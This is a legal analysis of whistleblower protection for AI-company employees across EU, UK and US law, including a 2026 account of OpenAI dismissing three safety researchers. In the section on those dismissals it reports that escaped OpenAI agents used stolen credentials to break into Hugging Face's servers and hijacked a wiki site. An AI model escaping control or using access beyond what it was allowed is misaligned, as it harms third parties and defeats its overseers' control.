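Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, propose standards that could apply to any agency that receives reports about AI. The agency should have technical experts available, keep both the information and the whistleblower's identity confidential, and publish anonymised figures on its cases and how long they took. It should also acknowledge a report and give substantive feedback within fixed periods. Ganz and Koch cite European limits of seven days for the acknowledgement and three months for the feedback. Three months is too long for a warning about a model that the company will release next week, so the agency would also need an emergency procedure.

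The hardest design question is whether the law should protect only reports to this office. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this limit would ease companies' concerns about trade secrets. Congress could pay for one secure system and one expert staff instead of trying to improve security and expertise at every agency. Employees would know where to report, and companies might have less reason to oppose a law that covered a wide range of dangers.

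But an exclusive office would also be a single point of failure. If its director was close to the industry or under political pressure to ignore a report, the employee would have no other protected recipient. A hacker who broke in could steal secrets from every major developer at once. And an engineer who went to the FBI or the Attorney General by mistake would lose her protection, even though the company's secret might be safe there. She would not lose it under the federal trade secret immunity. Ganz and Koch would instead protect reports to attorneys general, relevant agencies, law enforcement and members of Congress.

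The Institute for Law & AI also suggests a compromise. Congress could protect reports of any substantial and specific danger, even if it breaks no law, but only if the employee sends them to the designated office. Existing protections for reports of lawbreaking could remain unchanged. This is better than making that office the only protected route for all reports, because nobody would lose a route they have now. An employee warning about a lawful danger would still depend on one office, so the law should let her go to a second recipient, such as an inspector general, if the office misses its deadline.

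## How does European law handle trade secrets in whistleblower reports?

In the European Union, an employee may include a trade secret in a whistleblower report if she has reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing it is necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. She then has a defence against trade secret, contract and copyright claims, her job is protected, and in some circumstances she may go to the press. Since August 2026 these rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They give much less protection to someone who reports a danger that involves no breach, and they don't protect an engineer employed in San Francisco who reports to EU authorities.

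### The public interest exception in trade secret law

The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires each EU member state to give companies similar rights, through its own national law, to sue over stolen secrets. Article 5 lists cases in which a court must dismiss the owner's claim. One is when someone disclosed a secret "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", provided that she acted to protect the general public interest. The article also protects the exercise of freedom of expression, including by the media, and workers who disclose secrets to their representatives.

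Unlike the US immunity, this exception doesn't depend on who received the secret. It also seems to cover some lawful conduct, since "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" would otherwise add nothing to "illegal activity". When Germany passed its version in 2019, the government's explanatory notes gave the example of a company that uses child labour in a country where that is legal. But the directive doesn't define misconduct, and an employee can't be sure that a judge would apply the word to a risky AI release. According to the European Parliament's summary, the exception requires the wrongdoing to be "directly relevant".

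The Commission's 2013 proposal would have protected a disclosure only if it was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. Abazi (2016) writes that the proposal showed little regard for whistleblowers and that Parliament pushed for better exceptions. The final Article 5 contains no necessity test. German business associations complained in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016) that the article protected informants too strongly. Their complaint had some merit, because its wording could excuse an employee who published an entire training method to expose a minor offence.

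Article 5 applies only to the civil claims that the directive regulates. It doesn't stop a company from dismissing the employee or a prosecutor from charging her.

### When a report that contains a secret is lawful

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches they learn of through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it. The directive applies to specified areas of EU law, such as product safety, public health and data protection. Breaches include conduct that is formally legal but defeats the purpose of a rule. For example, an AI company might run a required safety evaluation using only tests it knows its model will pass.

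Under Article 21, an employee whose report meets these conditions does not break any restriction on disclosure and is not liable for the report. If the report includes trade secrets, disclosing them counts as lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive. The employee can ask a court to dismiss a claim for breach of secrecy, breach of copyright or disclosure of trade secrets. Article 24 prevents employers from using a contract to waive these rights. European law therefore protects the employee from contract claims as well as trade secret claims over the same report. US courts have not settled whether an employee who is immune from a trade secret claim can still lose a contract claim.

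The main limit is that the employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive's preamble excludes "superfluous" information. For the engineer whose company's model helps novices grow a virus, the test result is clearly necessary. The prompts that defeated the model's safeguards may be necessary if officials have to repeat the test, but a description of the training method probably isn't.

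This test is easier for an employee to apply than the US requirement that she act "solely" to report or investigate a violation, because she can check each page against the breach she is reporting. The preamble also makes her motive irrelevant, whereas under the US requirement an employer can always speculate about it.

European law also gives employees more protection than US law when they copy documents. An employee is not liable for obtaining the information unless she committed a separate crime to get it. The preamble protects people who copy documents or remove them from the premises in breach of contract, and even those who read a colleague's emails or open files they don't normally use, but it excludes hacking. The employee in *O'Day*, who lost his US case after searching his supervisor's desk, might have won under this rule if he had been reporting a breach of EU law. However, opening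 a colleague's emails may itself be a crime in some countries.

If an employer punishes a whistleblower, she has to show only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds for its action. Member states must also penalise companies that bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers.

These protections depend on national laws, some of which are inadequate. A 2024 Commission review found that national rules exempting whistleblowers from liability needed improvement. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five countries to pay penalties, including €34 million for Germany, for failing to put the Whistleblower Directive into national law on time. So an employee should check her country's law before she discloses a trade secret.

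### Deadlines and going public

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, and each member state must designate authorities to receive external reports. Employees may go straight to an authority. Governments must encourage them to report internally first only when the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation.

Both the company and the authority must acknowledge her report within seven days and give her feedback within three months. An authority can take six months if it has good reason. Feedback means telling her what action the recipient has taken or plans to take, and why. The recipient doesn't have to finish its investigation by the deadline.

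Article 15 protects an employee who goes public if she meets any one of these conditions:

- She reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to work, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

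The irreversible-damage condition could matter a great deal in AI. Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of the virus model next week. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an employee who reasonably believes that the release would break EU law has a strong case for telling a journalist now. The necessity test still applies to what she tells him. He needs to know that the model failed its test, but readers don't need the prompts, and publishing them would make the danger worse.

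Under Article 16, an authority that receives a trade secret must not use or disclose it for purposes "beyond what is necessary for proper follow-up". It could show a training method to an expert assessing the report, but not to a public laboratory that wants to build a similar model.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Commission considers this protection to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Some earlier reports were already protected because they also concerned an area the directive covered, such as product safety.

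The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 87. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An employee who reports today that a hiring system does not meet those requirements may therefore not be reporting a breach. The directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", but a company could answer that it still has a year to comply.

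Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

An employer might also dispute how Article 87 applies in a particular country. When the EU passed the Digital Markets Act, it added that law to the directive's annex of covered legislation, but it did not add the AI Act. If a national whistleblower law protects only reports about legislation on a fixed list, a company could argue that the AI Act isn't on it. The employee could respond that Article 87 is part of an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state. This is a good argument, but she might have to make it in court.

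Article 78, on confidentiality, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, "including source code", according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. Outside experts who help the AI Office therefore have the same duty as its staff. The article makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity and must delete data once they no longer need it.

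These rules don't guarantee that a document will stay inside the AI Office. The July 2026 amendment lets a company under investigation over certain AI systems see parts of the Office's file. The company has no right to see confidential information, but the Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, and that could help the company identify the person who sent the document.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

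The European Commission opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a developer that the AI Office supervises. They can report in any EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the progress of their report and answer questions anonymously, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

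The inbox also helps protect trade secrets, because an employee can first describe the breach in general terms and wait for officials to ask for particular documents. Their request is good evidence that disclosing those documents was necessary.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the Commission on the reporting tool's policies, so it isn't neutral, and it says it can't verify how these protections work in practice. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the AI Office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it is the right body to handle it. The Office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

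An employee has to choose the right form carefully, because the Commission also runs a general complaints tool that requires a name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. A separate channel takes complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the company accused in such a complaint can get access to the file, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing it.

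The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the AI Office's whistleblower tool or what came of their reports. The directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics where they have them, but this duty doesn't apply to the AI Office. Without such figures, people outside the Commission can't tell whether the tool works.

People outside the EU can use the tool too. AIWI suggests that a Californian employee might choose it for its confidentiality and the Office's technical expertise, but warns that European law would not protect her from retaliation. Her employer could also sue her in California if it found that she had uploaded a secret test report, because the US immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. AIWI does not mention this risk, but it means she should leave the secrets out.

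### *Halet v. Luxembourg*

People whom neither directive protects may still be able to rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The Convention binds 46 countries, including all EU members and the United Kingdom. The leading case on whistleblowers is *Halet v. Luxembourg*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2023.

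In 2012 Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. A French television programme used some of them in a report on how such companies legally reduced their taxes through Luxembourg. PwC dismissed Halet, and a Luxembourg appeal court fined him €1,000. The court reasoned that the documents had revealed nothing essential or new, so the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest.

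The Grand Chamber applied six criteria from an earlier case, *Guja v. Moldova* (2008):

- whether the person had other channels for the disclosure
- whether the information was authentic
- whether the person acted in good faith
- how strong the public interest in the information was
- how much harm the disclosure did
- how severe the penalty was

The Grand Chamber ruled for Halet by twelve votes to five. It found that the Luxembourg court had taken too narrow a view of the public interest, since information can contribute to a debate that has already begun, and had considered only the harm to PwC. It also held that even a small fine was disproportionate because a criminal conviction can deter others from speaking. Luxembourg had to pay Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

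The judgment is important for AI because it covers disclosures about lawful conduct. The court recognised a public interest in information about illegal acts, legal but reprehensible acts, and matters that cause public controversy. This interest is strongest for illegal acts and weakest for matters that are only controversial. An employee who revealed that her company had lawfully released a dangerous model could rely on the ruling and also argue that no authority had the power to act on her report.

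But *Halet* would help her much less if she published a training method. The leaked tax returns embarrassed PwC's clients, whereas a leaked training method could benefit competitors for years and might help others build the same dangerous model. A judge would count this harm against her. The six criteria are also about as unpredictable as the American public interest privilege that Menell wanted Congress to replace. Halet won more than ten years after he gave the journalist the documents.

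### The same report in Europe and the United States

Suppose two engineers, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, learn that their company has released the virus model to customers worldwide. Each wants to send the full test report to an official in her region.

If the release breaks no US law, the San Francisco engineer has at most SB 53's job protection and probably has no immunity from a trade secret claim.

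The Dublin engineer is in a better position because the release may well break EU law. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If she has reasonable grounds to believe that the company failed to address these risks, she can send the AI Office the parts of the test report needed to reveal the breach. The company may not dismiss her for this or recover damages from her.

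The San Francisco engineer might be able to use this argument. Section 1833(b) refers to "a suspected violation of law" without specifying whose law. She could therefore claim immunity for telling a US official, in confidence, that her company seems to be breaking the AI Act. No court appears to have ruled on this, and her employer would reply that Congress meant American law.

The comparison between European and American law changes if the danger breaks no rule in either place. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, so it may not apply to a dangerous model that a company uses only for its own research. The AI Office's tool invites reports of activities that could endanger health or public trust, but the Whistleblower Directive doesn't protect an employee who reports something that is neither a breach nor an evasion of EU law. If the company sued her, she would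 have to rely on Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, and she might have no protection for her job. SB 53 or New York's whistleblower statute could protect an American employee's job, but she would have no immunity from the lawsuit.

Member states can offer more protection than the directive requires. France protects people who report a threat to the general interest, whether or not anyone has broken a law. A researcher who warns about a danger that breaks no law is therefore better protected at an AI company in Paris than at one in a country that has adopted only the directive's minimum.

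European law also differs from US law in protecting some public disclosures. Ganz and Koch describe such protection as unprecedented in the US and don't recommend that American legislators copy it.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, left the EU before the Whistleblower Directive took effect. Its Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure. These include a danger to any individual's health or safety, even if no law is broken.

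A worker who reports to an outside authority under the Act must choose from a list of "prescribed persons", each with a defined area of responsibility. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive, the Information Commissioner and members of the House of Commons. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the recipient's area and that the information is substantially true. If she chooses the wrong body, she has to meet stricter conditions to be protected. No body on the list has general responsibility for AI safety, and the government's AI Security Institute does not appear to be on it. A DeepMind researcher could therefore have weaker protection if she reported a dangerous model to the officials best able to understand it than if she told her member of Parliament.

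The Act makes a confidentiality agreement void insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure, but it gives no express immunity from a trade secret claim. A worker facing such a claim needs a defence that English judges developed. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), two former employees gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breath-testing machine used by the police. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because drivers risked wrongful convictions, even though the manufacturer had done nothing wrong.

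## Is an employee protected after telling the press or an outside safety group?

US law usually does not protect an employee who takes a warning to a journalist or a private safety organisation. Her company can normally dismiss her for it, and can sue her if the warning contains a trade secret. A few laws protect public statements, mostly about working conditions. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it reportedly suspected of sharing information with an outside expert. The researchers deny doing so, but the law probably would not protect that kind of disclosure.

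### Where US protection stops

Most private employment in the US is "at will", meaning a company may dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An employee who talks to the press is therefore protected from dismissal only if a law covers that particular disclosure. The First Amendment doesn't protect her, because it restricts the government, not private employers.

California's § 1102.5 and SB 53 protect only reports made to officials or people inside the company, as would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill. The federal trade secret immunity covers only disclosures to officials and attorneys.

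Courts read lists of protected recipients literally. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weaknesses in the company's compliance with financial reporting law. They sued under 18 U.S.C. § 1514A, the law on fraud at listed companies. They argued that talking to a reporter was an indirect way of informing Congress or investigators, since a newspaper story could lead them to act. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because Congress had named the protected recipients and the media were not among them. A judge would probably read the AI bill the same way, since its list is similar.

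There are practical reasons for leaving journalists off the lists. Unlike an official, a journalist has no power over the company and usually no duty to keep its secrets. It is also hard to stop a journalist from publishing. In *Ford v. Lane* (1999), Ford had probably shown a violation of trade secret law, but a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from publishing the company's internal documents because the First Amendment rarely allows a court to forbid speech in advance. In such cases, the only claim worth bringing may be the one against the employee who leaked the documents.

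A journalist can offer a source some anonymity, though. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple tried to find out who had leaked plans for an unreleased product to two websites. A California appeal court let the sites withhold their sources' names under the state's protections for reporters. A safety researcher who receives a leak but doesn't publish news would have a much weaker claim to those protections. The protections also don't stop a company from looking for the source among its own staff.

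### The narrow exceptions

The most important exception is the National Labor Relations Act, a federal law that protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They may take their complaint to the press. If several testers tell a reporter that launch deadlines force them to work 80 hours a week, their company generally may not dismiss them for it.

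The Act gives much less protection to employees who warn about the product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that the Act didn't protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were acting for the patients and not for themselves. An engineer who tells a newspaper that a model could help someone grow a virus is in much the same position as the nurses. The Act also excludes supervisors and managers, so a researcher who runs a team may have no protection under it at all.

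California Labor Code § 232.5 separately forbids employers to punish an employee for disclosing information about working conditions, even if the employee acts without colleagues. But it expressly doesn't permit disclosure of trade secrets or other proprietary information. Workers may also talk to the press about hazards to themselves. A federal court in Kansas held in 1982 that the main workplace safety statute protected a worker who had done so. This could help a data centre technician who tells a reporter about faulty wiring, but not an employee worried about danger to the public.

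California also forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which its courts have read to include campaigning for a cause. An engineer who publicly supports an AI safety bill using public facts has a fair claim to protection, but she probably doesn't if she reveals a confidential test result.

Connecticut offers the broadest protection. Its General Statutes § 31-51q lets private employees sue if their employer punishes them for speech that the First Amendment would protect from government punishment, unless the speech substantially interferes with their work or their working relationship with the employer. The statute doesn't limit protection to speech made to particular recipients. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the state's Supreme Court held that the statute can protect even speech that is part of someone's job, if the speech concerns serious wrongdoing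 or threats to health and safety. A company could still argue that leaking a secret destroys the working relationship, and the statute doesn't protect staff in San Francisco.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The dismissals followed the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that a swarm of escaped OpenAI agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

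On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated such coverage as a possible leak and began looking for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which retells Wall Street Journal reporting. The company also had reason to worry about spying because the authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

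OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company found that the chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on.

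OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers by 1 October, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story. The company told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", and alleged a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That isn't obviously the same as model designs, though a company could claim either as a trade secret.

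The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter, which they posted online. They addressed it to three of the company's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking to The Information or any misconduct in their dealings with METR, and said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, and expressed concern that it might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR.

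Each of the three reported a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department never finished removing it after she asked. Balesni says the reason was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations.

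The next day, OpenAI defended firing the researchers, saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", as CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident in its comments to Fortune.

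Few of the important facts are settled. Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an investigation, and Korbak's role with METR is well documented. The accounts of the phone checks and Signal chats come from press reports. It is still only an allegation that the researchers gave anyone confidential information, which they deny, or that OpenAI punished them for their views on safety. The disappearing messages don't prove either allegation. Many people use them for privacy, but they may also have left the researchers without a record to show that what they sent was harmless.

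Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, but a company doesn't have to answer a letter from individual members of Congress. Neither OpenAI nor the three appears to have gone to court by the end of October.

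### Whether the law protected the three researchers

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* and commented before the researchers published their letter. Bullock said that California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government or inside the company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. But he added that this did not make it right for OpenAI to dismiss the three, and that he would wait for more facts before judging whether it was.

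Bullock is very probably right about the law. The labour law exception is unlikely to help the researchers, because the ability to monitor a model isn't a working condition. It might help colleagues who protest together against the firings, because job security is a working condition.

Critics of OpenAI mostly don't address whether the dismissals were lawful. Casar wrote that the company appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", and a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) accused Altman of "firing the very people hired to keep us safe". The researchers say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. All of this could be true even if the dismissals were lawful.

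If Korbak's account is accurate, it also reveals a gap that Bullock's summary doesn't address. Korbak had permission to talk to METR, so telling it what his job required would be neither trade secret theft nor a breach of contract. But § 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, and METR is a private nonprofit. A company can therefore apparently dismiss an employee for being too candid with an outside investigator it asked him to help.

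The researchers would have a better claim if they had also reported a danger internally. The Wall Street Journal describes them as having campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems open to scrutiny. Making such general arguments probably doesn't count as reporting a "specific and substantial danger", which SB 53 requires. But if one of them had told a superior about a particular catastrophic risk, she could argue that this report contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, which it could probably do by proving that she had leaked confidential designs.

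In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of an internal memo he had written about security. OpenAI's motive remains disputed, but sharing even a harmless document with outsiders can give a company a lawful reason to dismiss someone whose internal warning it disliked.

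California Labor Code § 980 generally bars employers from demanding to see employees' personal messages, but it lets them request messages that they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI would probably rely on that exception to justify the phone checks. The company may therefore ask to see an employee's conversation with a safety group even if she used her own phone.

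Employees could have reported their concerns to government officials. In the week of the dismissals, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and the risks of its models, according to Nolan, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. California law would have protected an employee who reported a suspected violation of law to either office, though § 1102.5 might not have protected the disclosure of any trade secrets in the report.

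### Should the law protect public disclosures?

Officials sometimes can't or won't act on a warning. If a company lawfully releases a model that helps novices grow a virus, California's attorney general may have no grounds to intervene, and an engineer's report could go unread while people download the model. Customers, investors and legislators can respond to a news story even if the attorney general has no legal power to act.

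Telling the press can also work much faster than an investigation. In 2003, shortly after the US government warned of a possible hijacking plot, air marshal Robert MacLean learned that it was cancelling overnight missions to save on hotel costs. He told a reporter, members of Congress protested, and the government reversed the decision within 24 hours. It dismissed him three years later when it discovered that he was the source. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two. Federal employees may disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety unless a statute specifically prohibits it, and only an agency regulation had prohibited his disclosure.

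US law protects some public warnings by government employees. Other countries extend such protection to workers at private companies. Article 15 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects public disclosure on certain conditions. Britain's Employment Rights Act can protect a worker who tells the press about an "exceptionally serious" failure, if going to the press was reasonable and the worker didn't do it for personal gain.

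OpenAI's record gives the argument some support. Its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and Nolan reports that the company apparently knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident. Casar's letter, citing The New York Times, says that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast. A public warning might have changed their minds. But outsiders exposed the wiki incident without needing OpenAI's secrets, so it is better evidence for publicizing problems than for leaking secrets.

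The main argument against protecting public disclosure is that nobody can undo it. In December 1999 the film industry's licensing body for DVDs sued Andrew Bunner, who had posted a program for breaking DVD encryption. The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that the First Amendment did not prevent a court from ordering him to take it down. An appeal court threw out the order in 2004 because the program had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer a secret. The same could happen to a training method that an employee made public. An engineer who published the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards would also be giving them to people who might misuse them, as well as to competitors.

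Employees can also misjudge what they see. A tester may know that a model failed but not that another team later fixed the problem. An official who receives her report can find this out with a few questions. If she goes to a newspaper instead, a later correction might repair the company's reputation, but it can't make the disclosed information secret again. Companies might also respond to a broad law by showing test results to fewer people, so fewer insiders would be able to notice a danger.

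In two papers AIWI published in July 2026, Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosures in US law, while Gitau and colleagues propose protecting them on certain conditions.

The conditional approach is better, provided that it protects warnings to the public without also protecting the release of trade secrets. Congress could protect an employee who tells a journalist that a model failed its biological weapons test if she reasonably believes the danger is serious, and either an agency has failed to respond within a short deadline or the harm is imminent. It could leave her liable for publishing the prompts, code or training method. This would address most of the concern about rivals and attackers, though some false alarms would still reach the public.

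Such a rule would be difficult to apply in a case like Astra, where the reported concern was the design itself, because it made the model's reasoning less visible. An employee could say publicly that people can no longer follow the model's reasoning, without explaining why. But competitors might infer even from that that a less readable design was worth trying, and a company could reasonably call this a valuable secret. Legislators would have to decide whether the public's interest in knowing about such a change outweighs the company's loss of the secret. It probably does for a safety property this important, as long as the employee doesn't describe the technique.

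### An evaluator bound to secrecy

A specialist evaluator with a duty of confidentiality falls somewhere between a government agency and the press as a recipient of disclosures. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models, so more employees are likely to deal with them.

Suppose the engineer with the virus findings sends her full test report to an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement with her company. She has the company's consent if it has authorised the evaluator to see that report and her to send it, but not if the agreement covers only a different model. Either way, the report probably remains secret because the evaluator isn't allowed to publish it or pass it to a rival, so most of the case against telling a newspaper doesn't apply.

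An outside evaluator is not a government body, a superior or a colleague, so neither § 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects the engineer's job if she gives the evaluator the report. The trade secret immunity doesn't clearly cover her either. If the evaluator was going to forward the report to an agency, she could argue that she was disclosing it to an official "indirectly", but no court appears to have accepted this argument for an evaluator, and she would also have to suspect a violation of law. She would be safer giving the report to her lawyer, who could decide whether to hire an expert in confidence.

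There is a good case for changing this, because evaluators often have technical expertise that an attorney general's office may lack. Employees can also tell evaluators what to look for and where, which could matter a great deal when time is short. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research only six days inside the company after the Hugging Face breach, and critics complained about the lack of time and access.

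Evaluators also have weaknesses as recipients of reports. They depend on developers for access to models, so they may hesitate to pursue a complaint, and they can't order anyone to delay a release. Their computer security may be worse than the developer's. If the law protected reports to any group that called itself an evaluator, a competitor could set one up to collect secrets.

Congress could address the last two problems by protecting only reports to evaluators that a government agency has approved after checking their security and their independence from rival developers. Each evaluator would need a legal duty of confidentiality and a secure way to receive documents. A private chat with an evaluator's researcher would not qualify, so the rule would not have covered messages like those OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of sending to Greenblatt. The evaluator would also need a legal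 right to pass a serious warning to an agency without the developer's consent. Otherwise the developer could block the warning by enforcing its confidentiality agreement with the evaluator.

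## How can a warning be given without revealing the secret?

An employee can often warn people without revealing a secret if she gives each recipient only the details they need to act. A regulator, for example, may only need to know which document to demand from the company. This practice, known as tiered disclosure, works well when someone with legal powers can later get the evidence from the company, but badly when the company alone decides what to leave out.

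### Matching the detail to the recipient

Tiered disclosure involves two choices: who receives the information, and how much detail they get. The possible recipients range from a colleague who already has access, through lawyers, regulators, judges and outside evaluators, to the public. The detail can increase in steps too. An engineer whose company's new model helps novices grow a dangerous virus could reveal:

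- that the model failed a safety test
- which test it failed, and by how much
- where the company keeps the results
- the results themselves, including the prompts that defeated the safeguards
- how the company trained the model

An official can usually start work with the first three. A newspaper reader needs only the first, and hardly anyone outside the company needs the last.

A training method that can be described in two sentences may be worth more to a competitor than 300 pages of test logs. So the employee should ask of each item, however short, whether the recipient could act without it and whether a competitor or an attacker could use it.

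Small details can also reveal more than a whistleblower intends. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which one it is, and even among themselves they use an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns its staff that confirming they don't have access to something reveals information by exclusion. A whistleblower makes the same mistake if she tells a friend that her worry has nothing to do with biology or hacking.

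### Getting advice first

Third Opinion, a free service from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is for insiders who aren't sure whether they have seen a real problem. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and submits it through an anonymous online tool. The initiative's staff help her find independent experts, pass her question to them and send back their answers.

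Suppose an employee suspects that someone has manipulated test results. She could ask an expert, "After graders mark a trial as a success, are there accepted reasons to change it to a failure?" The expert might answer that a grader may have misread the instructions or counted a trial twice. She can then check whether either explanation fits what she saw.

But a general question gets a general answer. If the danger lies in an unusual training method, she can't ask about it without describing it. And because the experts are neither officials nor acting as her attorneys, the federal trade secret immunity wouldn't cover her if her question revealed a secret.

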